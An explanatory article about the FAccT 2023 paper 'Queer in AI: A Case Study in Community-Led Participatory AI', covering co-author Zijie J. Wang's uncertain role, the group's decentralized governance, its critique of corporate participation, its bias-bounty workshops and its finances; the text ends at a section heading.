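# Zijie J. Wang and the paper "Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI"

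## What is the Queer in AI paper, and what part did Zijie J. Wang have in it?

Queer in AI is a volunteer organization of queer people who study or work in artificial intelligence. Its members first gathered in 2017 at an informal meetup during NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Over the next few years they organized workshops and social events at other conferences, paid graduate school application fees for queer students, and pressed publishers and conference organizers to change how they treat queer researchers. In 2023 they published a study of their own organization, *Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI*, by Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues. Zijie J. Wang, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech and later a safety researcher at OpenAI, is one of its 49 authors.

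Sources differ slightly on the group's age and size. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, dates the launch to 2017, while Georgia Tech's *Queer in AI Fosters Inclusion in the Research Community* (2019) says alumnus Rapha Gontijo Lopes co-founded the group in 2018. Both dates fit the paper's table of events, which lists a single meetup in 2017 and the first workshop a year later. USC Viterbi reported about 870 members in 47 countries in mid-2023. Co-author Maria Pacheco of the University of Colorado put the number at more than 500 in an interview for CU Boulder's *Queer in AI wins best paper*. The group has no president or officers, and members coordinate mostly on Slack, a workplace chat service.

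The paper appeared at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). ACM (2023) describes FAccT as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus. The 2023 meeting, the sixth, took place in Chicago from 12 to 15 June, and its keynote program included a conversation with the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The Queer in AI paper trains no model and proposes no algorithm, so it would look out of place at many AI conferences. It fit in at FAccT, where another paper that year was about what software engineers feel able to do about their ethical concerns. The Queer in AI paper first appeared as a preprint in March 2023, and ACM published the final version on 12 June, on pages 1882 to 1895 of the conference proceedings.

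### What the paper argues

Participatory design means designing a technology or program together with the people it will affect. For example, a hospital might work out a new scheduling system with its nurses, rather than buy one and then train them to use it. Participatory AI applies this practice to AI systems, AI research, and institutions such as conferences and publishers.

"Community-led" also requires the affected community to start and control the work, not just be consulted or invited in by outsiders. For example, Queer in AI members complained to each other on Slack about conference registration forms that handled gender badly. That discussion led them to write a guide to running inclusive conferences, which no conference had commissioned, and they then took it to the organizers.

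The authors also rely throughout on intersectionality, the analysis of how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine and reinforce one another. For example, a queer student in a poor country who wants to apply to American graduate schools may face an entrance exam that costs several months' local wages, and the student's family may have cut off support. A program designed for queer students in rich countries would miss part of this problem, as would a program for poor students that assumed their families would help. The authors also draw on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea that people who do intersectional work should examine their own part in the arrangements they criticize, which is why much of the paper concerns Queer in AI's own failures.

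Participatory methods might redistribute power in AI, but few organizations have practiced them seriously, so their benefits and difficulties remain unclear. "Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI" presents Queer in AI as a case from which others can learn. The group rejected hierarchy in favor of decentralization, built aid and events by and for queer people, and tried to change institutions beyond its own membership. The authors think such communities help AI in ways a single research project cannot, by getting people used to taking part, welcoming people the field has marginalized, criticizing token or exploitative participation, and bringing participatory habits into conferences and publishing. But informal hierarchies still developed in Queer in AI, many queer scientists could not take part, and the money came largely from corporate sponsors. The authors think any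 participatory or community-led AI organization will have to solve these problems.

The people making this argument built the organization, so they know things no outsider would, but they also have an obvious stake in the conclusion.

### The award and the citations

The paper won a Best Paper Award at FAccT in 2023. It was one of six winners, according to *MTU ICC Paper wins Best Paper Award at FAccT 2023* (2023), a notice from Michigan Tech, the university of another winning team. The six may include honorable mentions, since FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* (2025) lists three winners and three honorable mentions, but the Michigan Tech notice draws no such distinction. All 49 authors share the award, so it doesn't show what any one of them contributed.

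Readers who search for the award may find a different Wang, whose name also shortens to "Z. Wang" in a reference list. Zichong Wang, a graduate student at Michigan Tech, won a Best Paper Award at the same conference for *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, a paper about keeping automated decisions fair as the incoming data change. Michigan Tech's *Grad Student Zichong Wang Receives Best Paper Award at ACM FAccT Conference* (2023) is about that award. Zijie Wang did not work on that paper.

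Crossref, a registry that links scholarly publications through their reference lists, recorded 53 citations of the Queer in AI paper in April 2026. A University of Colorado directory lists 41 citations but does not date the count. The difference is unremarkable because databases cover different publications and update at different times. The 53 citations show that other scholars have found the paper worth mentioning over about three years. They do not show that those scholars agreed with it, or that anyone ran an organization or a research project differently because of it. Some may have cited it only as one example in a long list.

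### Reading the byline

The order of names on the Queer in AI paper doesn't show who did most of the work or who supervised it. In most computer science papers, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it.

The computer science bibliography dblp gives the full byline in its entry *Zijie J. Wang*. The byline begins with the collective, "Organizers of QueerInAI", and then lists 49 individuals. USC Viterbi credits its student Nathaniel Dennler with 50 co-authors, which is slightly too high. The first 33 individuals are in alphabetical order by given name, from Anaelia Ovalle to Zijie Wang, with A Pranav under P. The remaining names, from Zeerak Talat to Luke Stark, follow no evident order.

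The paper has no explanation of its author order, but the list appears to be alphabetical by first name, which would explain why Zijie Wang is 33rd. Wang's position is therefore not evidence of a large or small contribution. Ovalle may well have led the writing, but being first in an alphabetical list does not establish that.

The break after the 33rd name is harder to interpret. The sixteen people who follow may have joined the list late or been less involved, but two cases count against reading much into it. Gontijo Lopes, whom Georgia Tech names as a co-founder of the group, is 43rd, so the later names are not all marginal members. Pacheco is 17th, well inside the alphabetical run, yet told the University of Colorado of having been only "a (small) part of this". That may be partly modesty, but a place among the first 33 is still poor evidence of having written much.

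The Queer in AI paper has no statement of contributions, which would settle what part Wang had in it. Many journals ask for such a statement, recording who designed the study, who analyzed the data and who wrote the text. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank the wider community for its activism and organizing, and Katta Spiel and Os Keyes for comments on earlier versions, but they do not specify which of them did what.

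Pacheco therefore gives the best account of how the list came about. In the interview with CU Boulder, Pacheco said that it covers everyone who had organized or volunteered for Queer in AI "at any point in time", and that some members, whom Pacheco did not name, had driven the writing and deserved recognition for it. This is one co-author's recollection in a friendly interview for a university website, and "everyone" is probably too strong. The group had put on 13 workshops and 35 social events by the end of 2022, and it would be surprising if only 49 people had ever helped. Some volunteers may not have wanted to appear on a public list. But even if the list leaves some volunteers out, by Pacheco's account everyone on it had done some work for the group.

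Wang's name on the paper is decent evidence that Wang organized or volunteered for Queer in AI at some time before the spring of 2023. It is not evidence that Wang wrote or edited any particular passage, so it would be wrong to quote a sentence from the paper as Wang's own opinion. Wang may have drafted whole sections or only helped at one event and approved the final text, and the record is consistent with either. Wang's name on the paper is also not evidence about Wang's private life.

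Less evidence is available about Wang's part in Queer in AI than about Dennler's. USC Viterbi reports that Dennler came across the group at NeurIPS in 2019, while demonstrating a hair-combing robot, and soon began volunteering, including by hosting a workshop on harms that AI systems may do to queer people. No comparable account of Wang has turned up, nor has any public statement by Wang about the paper or about volunteering for the group.

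Not much follows from that silence. Pacheco and Dennler spoke about the paper because their universities interviewed them about it. Georgia Tech's long profile of Wang, *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*, doesn't mention the paper, but it is about Wang's dissertation. The most prominent items on the home page where Wang posts career news all date from 2024, a year after the award.

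The Queer in AI paper is unusual among Wang's publications. Most of Wang's papers come from small teams and present a piece of interactive software, and Wang is the first author on many of them, in the usual sense that implies the main share of the work. Wang is the first of four authors on GAM Coach (2023) and the first of five on Farsight (2024). dblp lists one close parallel to the Queer in AI byline, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023), a collection of tests for language models with hundreds of authors. Wang is near the end of both bylines because they are ordered alphabetically by given name.

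### Wang's career

Wang studied machine learning at Georgia Tech under Polo Chau and defended a doctoral thesis in July 2024 on interactive tools that help people understand AI systems and guide their behavior. CNN Explainer teaches beginners how a type of image-recognition network works, and had drawn more than 436,000 visitors by 2025. GAM Coach shows rejected loan applicants what they would need to change to be approved, and Farsight warns developers when the prompts they are writing for a language model could lead to harm. In August 2024 Wang announced a first full-time job, as a safety researcher at OpenAI. In 2025 the thesis won an Outstanding Dissertation Award from SIGCHI, ACM's human-computer interaction group, and was one of five winners, according to Georgia Tech. Wang's home page still listed the OpenAI job in December 2025, and there is no sign of a move since.

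## Why does the paper object to participation run by companies and states?

Ovalle and colleagues don't trust the owner of a harmful AI system to share control of it with the people it harms. They base this distrust on two earlier claims, that AI systems have repeatedly hurt queer people and that the usual mathematical fixes miss much of the harm.

### Harms to queer people

Outing means revealing that someone is queer without that person's consent. Ovalle and colleagues blame AI-enabled surveillance and the monitoring of dating apps for outing people, and cite the case of a Catholic priest whose use of Grindr became public in 2021. This is a weak example of harm by AI, since anyone with an app's location records can follow one person without machine learning. But AI could make outing possible on a much larger scale. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues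 (2021) discuss a model that Stanford researchers built in 2017 to guess sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics have found serious flaws in that study, and Ovalle and colleagues deny that any model could detect sexuality. Tomasev and colleagues think a model with better data, such as records of online activity, might soon guess well. Even a model that guesses badly could endanger people in a country that punishes homosexuality.

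Tomasev and colleagues also describe software that treats queer speech as abuse. Drag queens often use mock insults, and one system for detecting toxic comments routinely rated their comments as offensive as those of white supremacists. It also gave high toxicity scores to the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian". A platform that relied on such scores would delete a lot of harmless conversation.

Misgendering means referring to someone as the wrong gender. Ovalle and colleagues report that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly fail to handle non-binary genders and pronouns. For example, a model might summarize an email about a colleague who goes by "they" and call them "he".

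AI has changed a lot since then, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports three tests in which language models wrote identifiably different text for queer and non-queer people. Different text isn't always worse, but a model playing a queer person may misrepresent queer people in general. On censorship, *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dorn and colleagues, who found that language models are biased in how they judge genderqueer dialect when screening for harmful speech. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. It would be surprising if those models had no such bias, but how often they misgender or censor people is uncertain.

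### What fairness tests miss

Computer scientists usually define fairness mathematically. Group fairness, for example, requires some statistic, such as a model's error rate, to be about equal across groups. In an appendix, Ovalle and colleagues object that these methods assume a person's identity is known, measurable, discrete and static.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect an illness. Of 1,000 patients who have the illness, 50 are queer. The model misses 20 of those 50 and 76 of the other 950, so its miss rate is 40% for queer patients and 8% for everyone else. A group fairness test would reveal this gap. But if the hospital has never recorded sexual orientation, it can calculate only the overall miss rate of 9.6% (96 of 1,000), which gives no sign of the gap.

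The hospital could start asking patients about their orientation, but if the answers leaked, people could lose their jobs or families, and in some countries their freedom. Queer people are so rare in many datasets that a few ordinary details, such as age and postcode, may identify one. Many patients would also decline to answer, so the hospital would test its model only on the queer patients who felt safe enough to answer. Some researchers have tried to infer orientation from doctors' notes instead, which risks outing patients who never meant to tell anyone.

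The other assumptions would fail even if the record were complete. Some patients have no correct answer to give on a form with two boxes for gender, and an answer that was right five years ago may be wrong now. Equal treatment can also be the wrong goal. Some researchers call a friend-recommendation system fair if its suggestions don't depend on users' identities. Such a system could recommend hostile strangers to queer users, many of whom went online to find people like themselves.

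Tomasev and colleagues describe one partial technical answer, distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to limit its error on the worst-served group even when nobody knows who belongs to that group. In the hospital, this might lower the 40% miss rate without anyone recording who is queer, although the hospital could not check whether it had. The critique in the appendix is therefore stronger against the usual tests than against mathematical methods in general. Tomasev and colleagues don't think mathematics is enough either, and they call for research in which queer people take part.

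### Participation on the owner's terms

Ovalle and colleagues agree that participatory methods could help, but they think top-down participation, in which the system's owner sets the terms, is usually brief, narrow and extractive. They take the term "participation washing" from *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), where it means token or exploitative involvement of a community to make a project look legitimate. For example, some cities require public workshops before they approve a building project, and a developer can hold the workshop, ignore what residents say and still get the permit.

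Sloane and colleagues use "participation" broadly enough to include the work people do when they label images or solve a puzzle to prove they are human, usually without pay and often without knowing that they are improving someone's model. Companies also consult people in short projects. Sloane and colleagues want participation as justice, meaning long partnerships that benefit both sides. They doubt that companies can manage this, because a company wants to sell one product in many places at little extra cost, while a partnership has to start afresh with each new community. This is a better argument than a general suspicion of corporations because it would apply even to a company with good intentions.

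Later reviews support the charge that participation is brief and narrow. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), most projects consult people briefly or during a single phase, while experts decide which problem to solve and what happens after release. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after developers have settled the goals and data. Both reviews are by people who favor participation, and *The urban right to AI* relies partly on Sloane and colleagues, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

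A harsher charge is predatory inclusion, which means including a marginalized group on terms that harm it or mainly serve the institution. Ovalle and colleagues cite research on student debt for this idea. A loan can get someone into college and still leave that person worse off.

The paper's example is EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, which met in Abu Dhabi in 2022. According to a footnote, EMNLP included Queer in AI to get its approval for the conference's safety measures. The group refused, citing the imbalance of power between the conference and trans people and its own reluctance to speak for the whole queer community. EMNLP's *LGBTQ+ Visitor Considerations* (2022), written mainly by a gay academic living in the country, is reassuring about most things, but it warns that border officials might turn away trans travelers whose documents don't match their appearance. It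 advises those travelers to attend online, and calls this "grossly unfair". Queer in AI would have been approving arrangements that could not protect some of its own members.

It is less clear whether "predatory" is a fair word. The guide is evidence that EMNLP asked queer residents for advice and published the bad news. Many people would expect a responsible organizer to show its safety plans to a group like Queer in AI, and the footnote doesn't record what EMNLP asked for or how. Relations cooled, at least for a time. Queer in AI held events at EMNLP in 2020 and 2021 but listed none for 2022.

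### Whether to take part at all

Ovalle and colleagues also ask whether marginalized communities should help design AI with companies that put profit ahead of their safety, but do not fully answer the question. Queer in AI still has ties to such companies, since corporate sponsors pay for much of its work. The authors propose a "culture of participation", in which marginalized people have a lasting part in AI research and institutions and hold more of the power there.

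They place research on a scale according to how much the community decides. Suppose a university team wants to study how chatbots answer queer teenagers. In community-informed research, the team runs the study but asks queer people what to look for or how to read the results. In community-involved research, queer people also help plan the study and make decisions. In community-led research, the team and the community decide everything together, from the study's design to any resulting policy, and the researchers are often members of the community. Deciding together gives the community slightly less control than the word "led" suggests.

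### Objections to the argument

The paper's most vivid example doesn't fit its argument well. To illustrate participation washing, Ovalle and colleagues cite a report in *Time* about Kenyan workers who labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI, which Wang joined the following year, could make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers earned less than $2 an hour and had too little psychological support. These are serious complaints about labor conditions, but participation washing means passing work off as a say in the design, and Ovalle and colleagues don't allege that anyone did this.

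Sloane and colleagues' broad definition would count the labelers as participants. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn against confusing participation with labor. Their narrower usage seems better here because labelers need decent pay and counseling, while a community that a company has consulted and then ignored needs some power over the decision.

Another objection to refusing to take part is that it may change nothing. If queer people decline to advise a social network on moderation, the company will go on moderating with less knowledge of them. Refusal works best when a community has something the company needs. Birhane and colleagues describe Māori speakers in New Zealand who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, then declined to share the recordings with companies. Queer people rarely have this leverage, because AI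 developers have already collected so much of what they have written online. Queer people can still withhold an endorsement, as Queer in AI did with EMNLP.

Refusal may also deprive some queer people of something they value. Participants in the workshop that Pranav and colleagues ran acknowledged that a therapy chatbot, despite its faults, might do more good than harm for someone who can't safely see a sympathetic therapist. That person has good reason to want queer people to help improve it.

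Birhane and colleagues make the case for participation inside institutions. Six of the seven authors worked at DeepMind or Google, and Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern. The group argues that participation can make decisions more transparent and accountable, and that affected people know things the designers don't. They also acknowledge its limits. One of their cases, a set of exercises for documenting datasets, gives participants fixed tasks and almost no chance to question what the data will be used for, though they still think it can produce better data.

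Community leadership does not prevent extraction either. Another of their cases is Masakhane, a self-organized community of more than 400 people that worked on machine translation for African languages and produced benchmarks for 39 of them. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could use this work to build profitable products that do little for the speakers. If so, it matters who owns the results as well as who runs the project.

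They also give a reason to treat states differently from companies, which Ovalle and colleagues group together. Citizens of a democracy are entitled to hold their government to account, and being consulted by a company doesn't replace that. This is a fair correction for democracies, but it offers little to queer people in countries that criminalize them.

Participation has sometimes changed a system. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes Wikinsert, a tool for Wikipedia editors. Participants in its design rejected automation, and the developers left out features that nobody wanted. The user study was small. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner and colleagues used a survey of queer people to build a test for language models and found considerable anti-queer bias in several of them. Further training on text by or about queer people reduced the bias somewhat, and social media posts by community members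 reduced it more than news articles by outsiders did.

But these are research projects, and they don't show how often a company changes a product because of what a community told it. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) catalogs 131 participatory AI projects and finds that the public evidence on them is uneven. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes comparing systems built with and without participation, which would provide the most useful evidence on this question. For now, the few successes show that participation on someone else's terms can be meaningful, though Ovalle and colleagues may still be right about the typical case.

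### Redesigning the bias bounty

Members of Queer in AI tried to apply this critique to bias bounties, in which a company invites the public to find biased or harmful behavior in its system and scores the entries against its own rubric. Some members had entered one that Twitter ran in 2021, and thought its rubric missed common harms to queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop they held at FAccT in 2022 on what queer people would want instead. Wang is not among the paper's 13 named authors.

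The workshop had two three-hour sessions, one online and one in person, and nine teams of roughly three to five people. An organizer joined each team. The three online teams revised an existing scheme for judging harms, while the six in-person teams picked an AI system, listed the harms it might do to queer people and built a scheme from that list. The organizers then sorted the teams' notes into themes.

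Seven teams discussed how AI systems misrepresent people's identities. Six discussed risks to users and to the people who enter bounties. Those who enter might out themselves by reporting a harm, or have to look at a lot of abuse aimed at people like them. Five teams raised concerns about who controls the systems and the bounties. One team wanted technology companies to provide "tooling, not governance". Participants also wanted to be able to say that a system should not exist, which is hard to do in a contest for improving it.

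Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot work unless power is more equal, by which they mean that the affected communities own the bounties. A community would decide whether to hold a bounty and how to judge the entries, and a company might contribute access or prize money. The researchers admit that communities would often have to find their own funding and test systems against the owners' wishes.

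This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Only three of the nine teams discussed how to run a bounty, and only two discussed who should own it. Every quotation on these subjects comes from the online teams, whose task was to criticize an existing scheme. The organizers opened the workshop with material on why people distrust AI companies, which may have influenced the answers. All the participants were attending FAccT, so they had technical knowledge and the means to go to a conference, both of which most queer people lack. The organizers did not seek approval from an ethics board, though participants consented to the use of their work. Nobody ran a community-owned bounty to see whether it found more, and one online team wondered whether it would simply reproduce "the same power structures".

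The group's more recent attempt was the workshop that Pranav and colleagues describe, held in 2025 at EurIPS, a European AI conference. Sixteen queer attendees formed four groups, and each group spent half an hour auditing a hypothetical system, such as a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers or a filter for sexually explicit images. All four groups traced harms to decisions made before anyone trains a model. For the image filter, the most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit". If the participants are right, a bounty on a finished product comes too late to fix the worst problems.

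Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that their worksheet may have steered the groups toward the same answer. They also had no ordinary technical audit to compare with, so they can't show that queer auditors catch harms that other auditors miss. And because the systems were hypothetical, no company had a product to change.

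## How does Queer in AI govern itself, and where does decentralization fall short?

To own projects such as bias bounties, communities need a way to make decisions. Queer in AI began with a conventional structure of a president and officers, but dropped it after two years. Ovalle and colleagues give two main reasons. Queer people are too varied for a few of them to represent the rest, and harassment campaigns often target prominent queer activists. Organizers were also short of time and outside support, so it made sense to spread the work among more people.

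The change only partly solved these problems. Queer in AI's older About page, from about 2022, has short biographies of two paid administrators and 17 leading volunteers, about half of them with a Twitter account. A harasser could still find people to target, though no one person had to take all the abuse. The organizers also didn't fully represent the community, since by their own account they lacked diversity in ethnicity, place of origin, gender identity, caste and disability. This matters less when nobody holds a position that implies they speak for everyone.

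### How the group worked in 2023

Queer in AI had roughly 870 members. About 64% were in academia, 21% worked in industry and 16% were undergraduates, though these shares appear to come from a survey with only 252 respondents.

Any member can volunteer. Someone who plans to attend a conference can organize a workshop or social event there, even without experience, and more experienced people help with speakers, equipment and money. Core organizers are volunteers with long organizing experience and access to some private discussions. The About page describes their jobs, which range from monitoring the mailing list to dealing with sponsors and supporting members in conflicts. Wang is not among the 17 core organizers listed there, which suggests a smaller or more occasional role, but the page covers only one moment in the group's history.

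The group also hires diversity, equity and inclusion administrators (DEIAs) as paid contractors for one-year terms. An undated Queer in AI call for applicants offers $35 an hour and suggests ten hours a week. Two people working those hours all year would earn $36,400, close to the $33,220 the group paid its two DEIAs in 2022.

Members coordinate most of this work in the same Slack channel where they introduce themselves, post memes and chat about their pets. Volunteers can answer a request for help without joining a committee, and they can step back when they are busy. For example, a doctoral student could help run a workshop in the spring and then take months off to finish a thesis, without having to resign from a post.

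The guide to inclusive conferences grew out of complaints on Slack. As conferences moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, organizers raised the problems with individual conferences, as they had done before, and then decided to collect their advice in one document. They started from existing good practice, asked members and other groups of marginalized researchers for comments, and revised the guide until a broad range of contributors agreed on it. They later extended it to in-person events. No board had to approve the project, so none could delay it. But reaching such broad agreement takes volunteers' time, and Ovalle and colleagues don't record how many people worked on the guide or for how long.

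### How open the group is

Ovalle and colleagues write that the group's exchanges "predominantly take place over public Slack channels". Only 4 of the 49 active channels were private, and those existed to protect personal information. But the number of channels is a poor measure of where discussion happens, since one busy private channel could hold more discussion than twenty quiet public ones.

Measured by the number of messages, however, most exchanges were private. Members had sent more than 133,000 messages, of which about 25,000, or 19%, were in public channels. Those public messages drew 57% of all views, so a public message had more than five times as many views, on average, as a private one. This is unsurprising, because a direct message usually has only one reader.

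The 108,000 private messages include one-to-one messages, which Ovalle and colleagues don't separate from those in the four private channels, so the total doesn't show that the group does four-fifths of its business in secret. Most of these messages could be as innocent as friends arranging dinner at a conference. But two core organizers could also settle a workshop's program in direct messages before anyone else heard about it. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would take a sample of important decisions, such as which sponsors to accept, and check whether ordinary members could have followed the discussion and joined in.

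"Public" also means open to people already in the Slack workspace. Queer in Robotics, a newer group that uses the same workspace, asks people who want to join to email an introduction and warns that requests without a proper bio might fail. This is a sensible precaution for a community that harassers might want to enter. Queer in AI is probably more open to its own members than most organizations, but the Slack figures are weak evidence of that.

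### Informal hierarchy

Ovalle and colleagues concede that hierarchy returned after Queer in AI no longer had officers. Newcomers depend on core organizers, who know how past events worked and whom to ask for help. Core organizers also take part in the rare decisions that involve personal information, which the group can't discuss openly. They have considerable power over the group's direction, and newer members can't always see how they use it.

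The group tries to remedy these problems by limiting each DEIA to one year and making people core organizers if they were active throughout the previous year. Promoting active volunteers seems more useful, because it lets people gain influence by doing the work. But it favors those who can do a year of unpaid work, and the paper describes no term limit for core organizers. Replacing the DEIAs every year may even add to the core organizers' power, since they will always remember more than each new DEIA.

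The call for applicants describes Queer in AI as having "no hierarchy", but also describes the DEIA as an "advancement leader" who represents the group at events. Each new hire picks three to five volunteers to form an accountability committee, and the hiring committee approves the choice. New hires are unlikely to pick people who would judge them harshly. The formal employer is Queer in AI's parent organization, oSTEM, a nonprofit for queer people in science and engineering. It has a chief executive and a board, on which one core organizer had a seat.

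Queer in AI also has a Safety Team. The group's *code of conduct*, last edited in September 2021, lets the team expel people for harassment, warn the organizers of major conferences about them and, in some cases, name them publicly. A team member accused of harassment must step aside, and anyone who distrusts the team can complain to oSTEM instead. These are good safeguards, but the code has no rule for how people join or leave the team. A group that wants to protect its members probably needs some people with these powers, and it isn't obvious how a decentralized group should choose them.

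### Who can take part

All of Queer in AI's activities require English. Its meetings usually suit European and American time zones, and many of its events take place at conferences that few researchers from poorer countries attend. Volunteers need a computer, an internet connection and enough income to work unpaid. Ovalle and colleagues also report that organizing has left people exhausted and anxious, especially disabled and neurodivergent members.

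In the group's survey of its organizers, 70% said they did not have enough time, and only 25% had received recognition for their volunteering from a boss or academic advisor. Judging by the paper's table of career stages, only 35 to 44 people responded. The exact number is uncertain because the group withheld small counts for privacy. The 70% is therefore roughly 25 to 31 people and the 25% about 9 to 11, or possibly fewer, because every question was optional.

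The survey may also understate the exhaustion, because it went only to organizers, and those who had already quit were unlikely to answer. The call for applicants supports this worry, since it reports that many volunteers spent between 5 and 20 or more hours a week on the group for long periods, often while also studying or working. Still, 75% of the surveyed organizers said the work had made them part of a community that brought them joy, which helps explain why they kept doing it.

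Decentralization causes some of the strain. Because people coordinate their own projects, newcomers and neurodivergent members can find it hard to follow what is happening. Hiring DEIAs takes some work off the volunteers, but it also creates a paid layer, and the group worries about the hierarchy that brings. More open discussions would improve transparency but give tired people more to read.

Ovalle and colleagues say that outreach has lowered some of these barriers but that much remains to be done. They also argue that no single community can include everyone, so researchers should look to several communities with very different structures. That argument is reasonable for a barrier like language, which would be expensive to remove, but it is a poor excuse for the meeting times, which the group could easily rotate.

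### Money

Ovalle and colleagues think funding is where the group struggles most to live up to its principles. They report that it spent $100,658 in 2022. The largest items were $40,435 to help queer students apply to graduate school and $33,220 for the DEIAs. Speakers' fees came to $14,500, travel and conference registration to $6,941, and emergency grants to $5,000. The appendix also lists $8,198 for venues, which brings the sum of the items to about $108,350, some $7,700 more than the stated total. This looks like a clerical error and doesn't change the general picture.

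The main text lists income of $78,000 from corporate sponsors, $13,711 from donations and $5,000 from grants, so companies provided 81%. The appendix adds $10,000 from oSTEM, which lowers the companies' share to 73%. The table below uses the appendix's figures and leaves out money carried over from earlier years.

| Source of income | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20,000 | none | none |
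| DeepMind | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Other companies | $67,500 | $77,500 | $58,000 |
| Donations | none | $33,288 | $13,711 |
| Grants | none | none | $5,000 |
| oSTEM | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $117,500 | $150,788 | $106,711 |
| Companies' share | 91% | 65% | 73% |

"Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI" reports that the group has been growing its donations, but that they fell by more than half in 2022. Many members are students or early in their careers and can't give much. Grants are also hard to get because many science funders leave queer people out of their diversity programs.

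Sponsors get a short speaking slot and a recruiting booth at events, along with the résumés of members who agree to share them. This is ordinary recruitment, and there is no evidence that a sponsor ever chose a speaker or changed a program. A more plausible worry is that organizers might hesitate to criticize a company that provides nearly a fifth of Queer in AI's income for the year, as DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple each did in 2022.

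But the group was freer to refuse sponsors than one would think from these percentages, because it entered 2022 with $174,021 left over from earlier years, enough to cover more than a year and a half of spending at that year's rate. Most of this reserve must have come from companies too, but they have little leverage over money they have already given.

Payments were far more centralized than anything else in the group. oSTEM allowed only one Queer in AI organizer to send money by PayPal, and oSTEM's chief executive had to make every wire transfer and card payment. Sponsors also committed money through oSTEM's website, where oSTEM (2021) described Queer in AI as "an oSTEM team". PayPal works badly in China, India and many African countries, so a speaker in Delhi might have to wait for the head of an American nonprofit to send a wire. US tax rules and false fraud alerts caused further delays.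 The limits on who could send money, a normal protection against theft, were hardest on the people outside the West whom the group most wanted to reach.

### The break with Google

On May 10, 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. They condemned its dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leads of its Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, whom The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021) identifies as a recruiter. The three groups thought Google had set a dangerous precedent for how companies treat critical research and the people who do it. They urged Google to permit research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. The break was to last until Google addressed the harm.

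The best evidence that sponsors did not control Queer in AI is that it gave up $20,000 a year from Google, 17% of its 2020 income. Its accounts for 2021 and 2022 list no money from Google.

However, DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave $20,000 in each of those years. The 2021 payment may have arrived before the joint statement, but the 2022 payment is harder to explain that way. DeepMind does not appear in the statement, and no explanation from the group has turned up. The organizers may have regarded DeepMind as a separate company, since it had its own management and had not dismissed any of the three women. That distinction would be fair if the aim was to pressure the managers responsible, but weak if it was to stop taking Alphabet's money. It would also be harder to draw today, because Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research team in 2023.

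### The group since 2023

Queer in AI was still active at the end of 2025 and seems to have kept much the same structure. Queer in AI (2025) lists nine workshop chairs and 17 core organizers in the proceedings of a May workshop. Seven of those core organizers were also on the About page from about 2022, and two more people from that page were among the chairs. So new people had moved up while experienced ones stayed, as we would expect from the rule about promoting active volunteers. Wang is not on the list, but it may cover only the people behind that workshop.

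In December 2025, Queer in AI held a workshop and social events at NeurIPS in San Diego, where Hafner (2025) opened the program with *Introduction to Queer in AI*. NeurIPS (2025) also announced a joint event in Mexico City, which Queer in AI organized with groups for Latinx researchers and for women. That event should be easier for some Latin American researchers to reach, but a single event does little to address language barriers or unpaid labor.

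Much less is known about the group's money. No accounts for the years after 2022 have turned up. The group still had sponsors in December 2024, judging by NeurIPS's program entry for the *Sponsor Booth Networking Session* (2024), which doesn't name them. Impala's *Out in Science Technology Engineering & Mathematics Inc oSTEM*, a profile based on the nonprofit's tax filing, shows $131,600 in support for oSTEM chapters and individuals in the year to June 2024. That includes help with graduate application fees, but there is no separate figure for Queer in AI. The *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship Application* (2023) offers up to $750 a person, down from $1,250 the year before, which could mean that money was tighter or that the organizers wanted to help more people.

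In the 2023 paper, Ovalle and colleagues promised several reforms. Experienced organizers would train new ones to handle finances, sponsorship and workshops. The group would interview members about barriers to taking part, refine its sponsorship policy with the community, and look for more reliable ways to send money. It is unclear whether any of this happened. The new core organizers may have gone through a training program, but they could just as well have learned informally, as their predecessors did. The 2024 sponsor session doesn't show whether the sponsorship policy changed, since a stricter policy might still allow some corporate sponsors.

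## What did the programs achieve, and what does the paper recommend to institutions?

Queer in AI spent more on helping people apply to graduate school than on anything else, and this program's results are the easiest to measure. It gave 160 people $127,772, or about $799 each, over three academic years, the last of which was still under way when Ovalle and colleagues wrote the paper.

| Academic year | Maximum per person | Recipients | Total aid | Average |
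|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021–22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022–23 (incomplete) | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

### Aid without a means test

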